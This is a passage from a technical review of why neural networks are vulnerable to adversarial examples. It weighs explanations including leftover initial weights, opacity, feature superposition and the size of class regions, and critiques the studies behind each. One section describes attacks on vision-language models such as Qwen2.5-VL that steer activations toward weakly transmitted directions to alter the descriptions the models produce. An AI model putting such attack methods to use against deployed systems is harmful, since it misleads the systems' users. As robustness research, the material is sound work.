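Adding noise to the unused direction lets the data constrain its weight, $w_2$, but small noise requires many examples. In the linear model, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $N$ examples leave an unwanted weight of roughly $1/(\sigma\sqrt N)$. With $\sigma=0.01$, it takes about 10,000 examples to reduce the weight to 1 and a million to reduce it to 0.1. The time gradient descent takes also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, and larger noise can reduce accuracy. Weight decay is a simpler remedy in this model because it shrinks $w_2$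 even when the data don't affect it.

Leftover starting weights can't explain every adversarial example. These weights differ at random between networks, so perturbations that exploit them should rarely transfer, yet about half of the ordinary perturbations in Nakkiran's experiment transferred. The leftover weights more plausibly explain some of the bugs.

To check whether a trained network's sensitivity is left over from its initial weights, one can find the directions in which the training inputs vary least and compute how fast the output changes along them. One can then retrain the network from smaller initial weights. If the sensitivity in those directions shrinks accordingly, it came from the initial weights.

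### Whether opacity is a cause

The argument that opacity is to blame starts from the fact that many rules can fit the same training data. If people could read the rule a network had learned, they would notice that it depended on a blue line and reject it. Because they can't read it, they put the fragile rule into use.

A model can be fully readable and still be fragile. The cat and dog classifier has just two weights, 1 and 40, so anyone can see what it does and why it fails. An opaque model isn't necessarily fragile at a given perturbation limit either. Adversarially trained networks also have millions of weights that nobody can easily interpret, but they resist many attacks that defeat ordinary networks.

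Networks are fragile even before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that for a random network and any fixed input, there is very probably a nearby input that flips the sign of the output. The distance between the two inputs is $1/\sqrt d$ times the length of the original input, up to a constant factor. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires constant depth, normally distributed starting weights, and enough channels (numbers per position) in every layer.

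The proof uses the fact that rotating the input of such a network is equivalent to drawing different random weights. If the network's function is odd, meaning that changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output, it is positive on half of the rotations and negative on the other half. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to both halves. Shafahi and colleagues used the same geometric fact, but here the randomness is in the weights, so the proof applies even though real images are tightly clustered.

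For a fully connected network with an odd activation function such as tanh and 3,072 inputs, the theorem gives a 90% chance of a sign change within about 18% of the input's length. With 150,528 inputs, the distance falls to 2.5%. The guarantee is much weaker for convolutional networks on ordinary photographs, because $d$ is then the number of channels at each position, which is only 3 for a colour image. Earlier researchers had proved similar results for fully connected networks.

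Opacity still makes the weakness harder to find and repair. In the linear model, an engineer can see a weight of 1.5 on an input that was always 0 and delete it, but in a deep network the same fault may be spread across thousands of weights. Thesing and colleagues similarly say that not knowing which structure a network has picked up makes its predictions harder to trust.

Fragile patterns may in turn cause part of a network's opacity. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. An explanation that shows only features people recognize, such as ears and whiskers, would leave out some of what the network uses. On this view, better explanations would require training the network differently.

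Researchers can measure how much opacity matters for a particular network by giving one group of testers an explanation of the network and another group only its outputs, then asking both to predict which perturbations will succeed. If the explanation helps the first group find and remove weaknesses that the second group misses, opacity was part of the reason those weaknesses had remained.

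## Causes in the network's internal representation

Two recent explanations, like Goibert and colleagues' hypothesis about barely trained connections, place the cause of adversarial vulnerability inside the trained network. One proposed cause is the overlap of features in a layer's activations, and the other is the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to each class.

### Overlapping features

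Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

A layer of two units can represent three features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120° apart. The overlap between any two features is the dot product of their arrows, which is −0.5. The next layer estimates a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations with its arrow and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the estimate for each is only 0.5. If all three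 are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and every estimate is 0. Packing features this way therefore works well only if they rarely occur together.

In general, if $h$ is the list of activations, $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength, the reading for feature $j$ before the ReLU is

$$f_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j).$$

When features overlap, each active feature adds a little to the readings of the others, and the sum of these additions to a feature's reading is called interference. Suppose that 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. On an ordinary input, perhaps one of the 50 is present at strength 1 and adds 0.1 to the target's reading, which a bias of −0.15 is enough to cancel. But an attacker who raises all 50 by just 0.05 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is more than the bias can cancel. Raising the target feature itself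 by 0.05 would add only a fifth as much.

The factor of five depends on how we limit the perturbation. If each feature has its own input, raising 50 of them by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.35. With the same L2 norm, an attacker could add 0.35 to the target by changing only the target's own feature. Under an L2 limit, the best attack uses all 51 features and gains only 22% over changing the target's feature alone. Interference is therefore more dangerous when the attacker can change many inputs at once without having to change each one less, as with an L-infinity limit.

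### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that interference could cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis tested this further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When features are usually zero, overlaps between them do little harm on average, so training packs more features into the same units. They trained 30 models, with the chance of each feature being present ranging from 100% to 10%, and attacked them with perturbations 10% as large as a typical input. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per unit.

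There was one clear dip, where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not explain it. A likely reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps only with the other, and the overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes the false signal.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs on which the models are tested, so this experiment alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing models trained on equally sparse features, with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained models had fewer features per unit, and their average overlap was about half that of the ordinary models. However, they were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are more robust than others, even with the same number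 of features per unit.

### Looking for superposition in real networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite a layer's activations $h$ as a longer list $z$ and to reconstruct $h$ from it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad h'=W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

Training minimises $\|h-h'\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction. For the layer with three features in two units, an ideal autoencoder would have three entries in $z$, one for each arrow. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

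Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers. One classifier was trained normally on ImageNet, and the others were trained against L2 attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis argue that denser superposition gives an autoencoder more features to model and more overlaps to untangle, so a lower error indicates less superposition. They could think of no other change that would lower the error.

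Adversarial training may make activations simpler in general. If they vary mainly along fewer directions, almost any compression method will reconstruct them better, whether or not the features overlap less. Fitting a plain linear compression to the same networks' activations would test this. If its reconstructions improved as much as the autoencoder's, the autoencoder result would be weak evidence about superposition.

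Gorton and Lewis used the same autoencoders to find the late jump in active features under attack. In the last stage of the ResNet18, projected gradient descent raised the number of active features 2.8-fold, while the fast gradient sign method raised it by only 2%. Interference would raise the count, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also switch on many features because an attacked image produces unfamiliar activations.

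The main limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that researchers can't yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network. The ResNet18 experiment changes robustness and measures a proxy for superposition, so it cannot show whether reducing superposition would make a real network robust, or how much of the network's vulnerability superposition explains.

### A result that contradicts the simple account

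If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often does the opposite. They first calculate each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, and then the number of effective features,

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

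Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition measured from the weights.

They then trained networks against increasingly strong attacks, varying task difficulty and network size. On two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60%. Networks with one hidden layer of only 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but grew up to fourfold in the late ones. The growth in the late layers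 disappeared in a network a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features as they become robust, while networks short of capacity lose some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet18 trained on it may well be short of capacity, in which case a drop in superposition would fit both studies.

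A larger number of effective features does not necessarily increase interference. A layer of 512 units could go from 100 features to 200 and still keep them all at right angles. But the results rule out the simple claim that adversarial training works by reducing the number of features in every layer.

The count depends on the autoencoder's size and on $\lambda$, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings. They did not intervene on superposition in any of these networks, so their evidence about causes is also correlational.

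### Whether attacks follow the overlaps

A more specific test is whether successful perturbations point in the directions expected from interference. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) begins with an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input through a narrow linear layer, the bottleneck. Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could check that a perturbation had fooled the network without changing the correct answer.

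For a given L2 size, the perturbation that most raises the score of a target class $t$ relative to that of the original class $s$ is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ contains the weights into the bottleneck and $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads evidence for class $c$. An input that supports some unrelated class changes too if that class's direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, against about 0 for random directions.

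This match is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, the predicted direction is exactly the gradient of the gap between the two scores. Projected gradient descent follows gradients, so it would find nearly the same direction regardless of what made the network vulnerable.

The experiments that changed the bottleneck's width are more informative. When the bottleneck had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. In another experiment, a network with eight classes and two bottleneck units classified 11.1% of inputs correctly under attack, while one with ten classes and five units classified 87.2% correctly. The second network had more classes to distinguish, but its additional units gave it far more room to separate them.

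Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain classes tended to occur together, in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. This account is compatible with the idea that networks rely on the same fragile patterns in the data, since in this account the data determine which features overlap.

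They then placed a bottleneck before the final layer of vision transformers and trained them on real images. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score up or down, and compared this with how much each class's direction overlapped with $w_t-w_s$, leaving out the original and target classes. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". Here are their averages on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 2/255:

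| Units in bottleneck | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 is partly a result of the network's architecture. The bottleneck has only two units, so two numbers determine the changes in all ten scores. Any attack that raises one class's score above another's must therefore change the remaining scores in a fairly predictable way.

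The last column is a serious problem for superposition as the main explanation. Going from two units to ten cuts the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points and falls from 20% to 15% as a share of ordinary accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is not just a sign of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%. That is fair, but judging by the same figures, overlap between class directions does not appear to be what makes these networks vulnerable either. The damaging interference could still occur in earlier layers, where nobody has labelled the features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

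They also found that the pattern can appear without a bottleneck. Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of directions the representation mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In He and colleagues' linear model, weight decay removes leftover starting weights, so it might fix one weakness while making another worse. We cannot tell from the correlation which effect on robust accuracy is larger.

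### Directions that a layer nearly deletes

An attack can also work by weakening a true signal instead of adding a false one through interference. Suppose a layer multiplies one direction by 1 and a perpendicular direction by 0.01. An activation of (1, 0) passes through unchanged. If an attacker rotates it to (0.6, 0.8), its length stays the same, but the layer outputs (0.6, 0.008), losing 99% of the second component.

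In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied such weak singular directions in Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, three models that describe images. Attacks designed only to change the internal activations also tended to move those activations towards the weak directions. When the researchers made this movement an explicit goal, the attacks changed the models' descriptions more than six existing attacks did. The improvement was large for Qwen2.5-VL and tiny for Gemma 3.

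Qwen2.5-VL had the largest proportion of very weak directions and its descriptions changed most, which fits the explanation. But the three models differ in many other ways, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose which layers to target by testing which ones made the attack strongest. The result is good evidence that weak directions help an attacker. To show that they cause vulnerability, researchers would have to strengthen them in one model and check whether it becomes harder to attack.

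### The size of class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study inputs instead of activations. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it. If so, every photograph of a dog would be close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

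To measure the set, they start from an image of random noise and change it by gradient ascent until the network is confident that it shows the chosen class. They repeat this up to a million times and compute how the resulting images vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th of the perpendicular main directions, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

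Three directions with equal variances give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, which compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that the network confidently accepts exponentially more images as cats than people do.

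The comparison is imperfect because the figures of 10 to 20 are for a collection of cat photographs, whereas people also recognise cats in drawings, paintings and very grainy pictures. The gap is so large, though, that a fairer sample would probably not close it.

### The distance formula

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

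$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\!\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second is the distance by which the image lies outside it in the remaining directions.

The radii are drawn evenly from 6 to 30, so $R$ is about 19.3. With $D=3{,}072$ and $d=20$, the second term is zero and the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509. At full dimension, the first term is zero and the formula gives about 11, but the simulation reported in the paper gives about 50. The formula's estimate is too low there because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, and a random image extends furthest beyond the ellipsoid along the short radii. Finding the nearest point on the ellipsoid exactly also gives about 50.

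Even a squared L2 distance of 50 is much larger than that of a typical adversarial example. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has a squared L2 norm of at most about 3. The model explains why the distance should decrease as dimension increases, but not why real networks fail at such small distances.

### Tests on trained networks

If the hypothesis is correct, more robust networks should have class regions with fewer dimensions, and random images should be further from those regions. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250, still far above that of photographs. The squared distance from a random image was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most.

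For most networks, the images found by the search looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, however, the classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions gave recognisable animals: horses (140 dimensions), dogs (133) and deer (80). But a network with 43% robust accuracy still had regions of up to 3,016 dimensions, so a nearly full-dimensional region does not rule out substantial robustness. The trends also appeared on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had regions of more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

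CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the region of images that score at least 0.6 with a given caption. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters. They take this as evidence that the region has little to do with the concept. However, ordinary photographs typically score only about 0.3 with a simple caption that describes them, so the threshold excludes most real photographs, and the region consists of images optimised to score highly.

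An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar estimate of size but found the opposite relation to robustness. It searched for confident images within random flat slices of image space. In three dimensions, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane, so the smallest slice that reliably meets a region reveals the region's dimension. Slices with far fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every CIFAR-10 class, which puts the regions above 3,000 dimensions.

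In that study, networks whose regions had more dimensions were more robust to random noise, blur and other common corruptions. More training data raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. Averaging the predictions of several networks, however, lowered the dimension even though it improves accuracy.

The two studies share two researchers, Fort and Ganguli, so their agreement on size is not fully independent. Their disagreement about robustness may come from the difference between random corruptions and deliberate attacks, or from their different definitions of dimension. Measuring both dimensions on the same adversarially trained networks would help separate these possibilities. On current evidence, a high dimension is not a general sign of fragility.

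### A cause or a restatement

The measured dimension may largely restate how easily the network can be attacked. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the final image is still almost pure noise, and noise varies equally in every direction. A million samples of completely unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{3{,}072}{1+3{,}072/1{,}000{,}000}\approx 3{,}063,$$

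where the small shortfall comes from having a finite number of samples. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's figure was about 3,060. For ImageNet-sized images, the same calculation gives about 131,000, and the ResNet-50's figure was just over 130,000. Salvatore and colleagues themselves found that the samples from ordinary networks have the flat spectrum of white noise.

A robust network requires larger and more organised changes, which lower the participation ratio and increase the distance. Much of the link between dimension and distance could therefore come from the search. Distances measured from real photographs closely follow those measured from noise, which supports using the distances as a measure of vulnerability but does not separate them from the dimension.

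High dimension alone also doesn't bring a region close to every image. For example, a classifier might call an image "dark" if its average brightness is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise. Both regions extend in all 3,072 dimensions, but if every pixel of an image has a brightness of 0.2, an attacker has to raise the average by 0.3 to change the answer. A classifier's vulnerability depends on how far its boundary is from the images people use.

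Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, so comparing more of the same networks will not settle whether one causes the other. A better experiment would penalize the dimension during ordinary training, without adversarial examples. If robust accuracy under AutoAttack then rose, engineers could lower the dimension to make networks more robust. If the dimension fell but robustness didn't change, a lower dimension would only accompany robustness without causing it.

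### Whether the two explanations conflict

Both explanations can be right, because superposition describes how a network computes its scores and the class region describes which images get a high score. If many unrelated features each raise the score for "cat" a little, then many small changes to an image will also raise that score, and the search will reach an image the network confidently classifies as "cat" from almost any starting point. Superposition would then be one reason class regions are easy to reach, but it can't be the only one, since a linear scorer with thousands of inputs and no overlapping features is also easy to push across a boundary.

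The interference explanation and the hypothesis of Salvatore and colleagues seem to conflict on how widening a network affects its robustness. If the number of features grows more slowly than the number of units, interference should fall and the network should become more robust. But Fort and colleagues found that wider networks had class regions with more dimensions. If that also holds for the participation ratio, Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that wider networks are easier to attack.

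Researchers could test this by training one design at several widths on the same images, without adversarial training, and measuring each network's feature overlap, participation ratio and robust accuracy. Widening only the last layer, as Stevinson and colleagues did, would not be enough, because features may also overlap in all the earlier layers.
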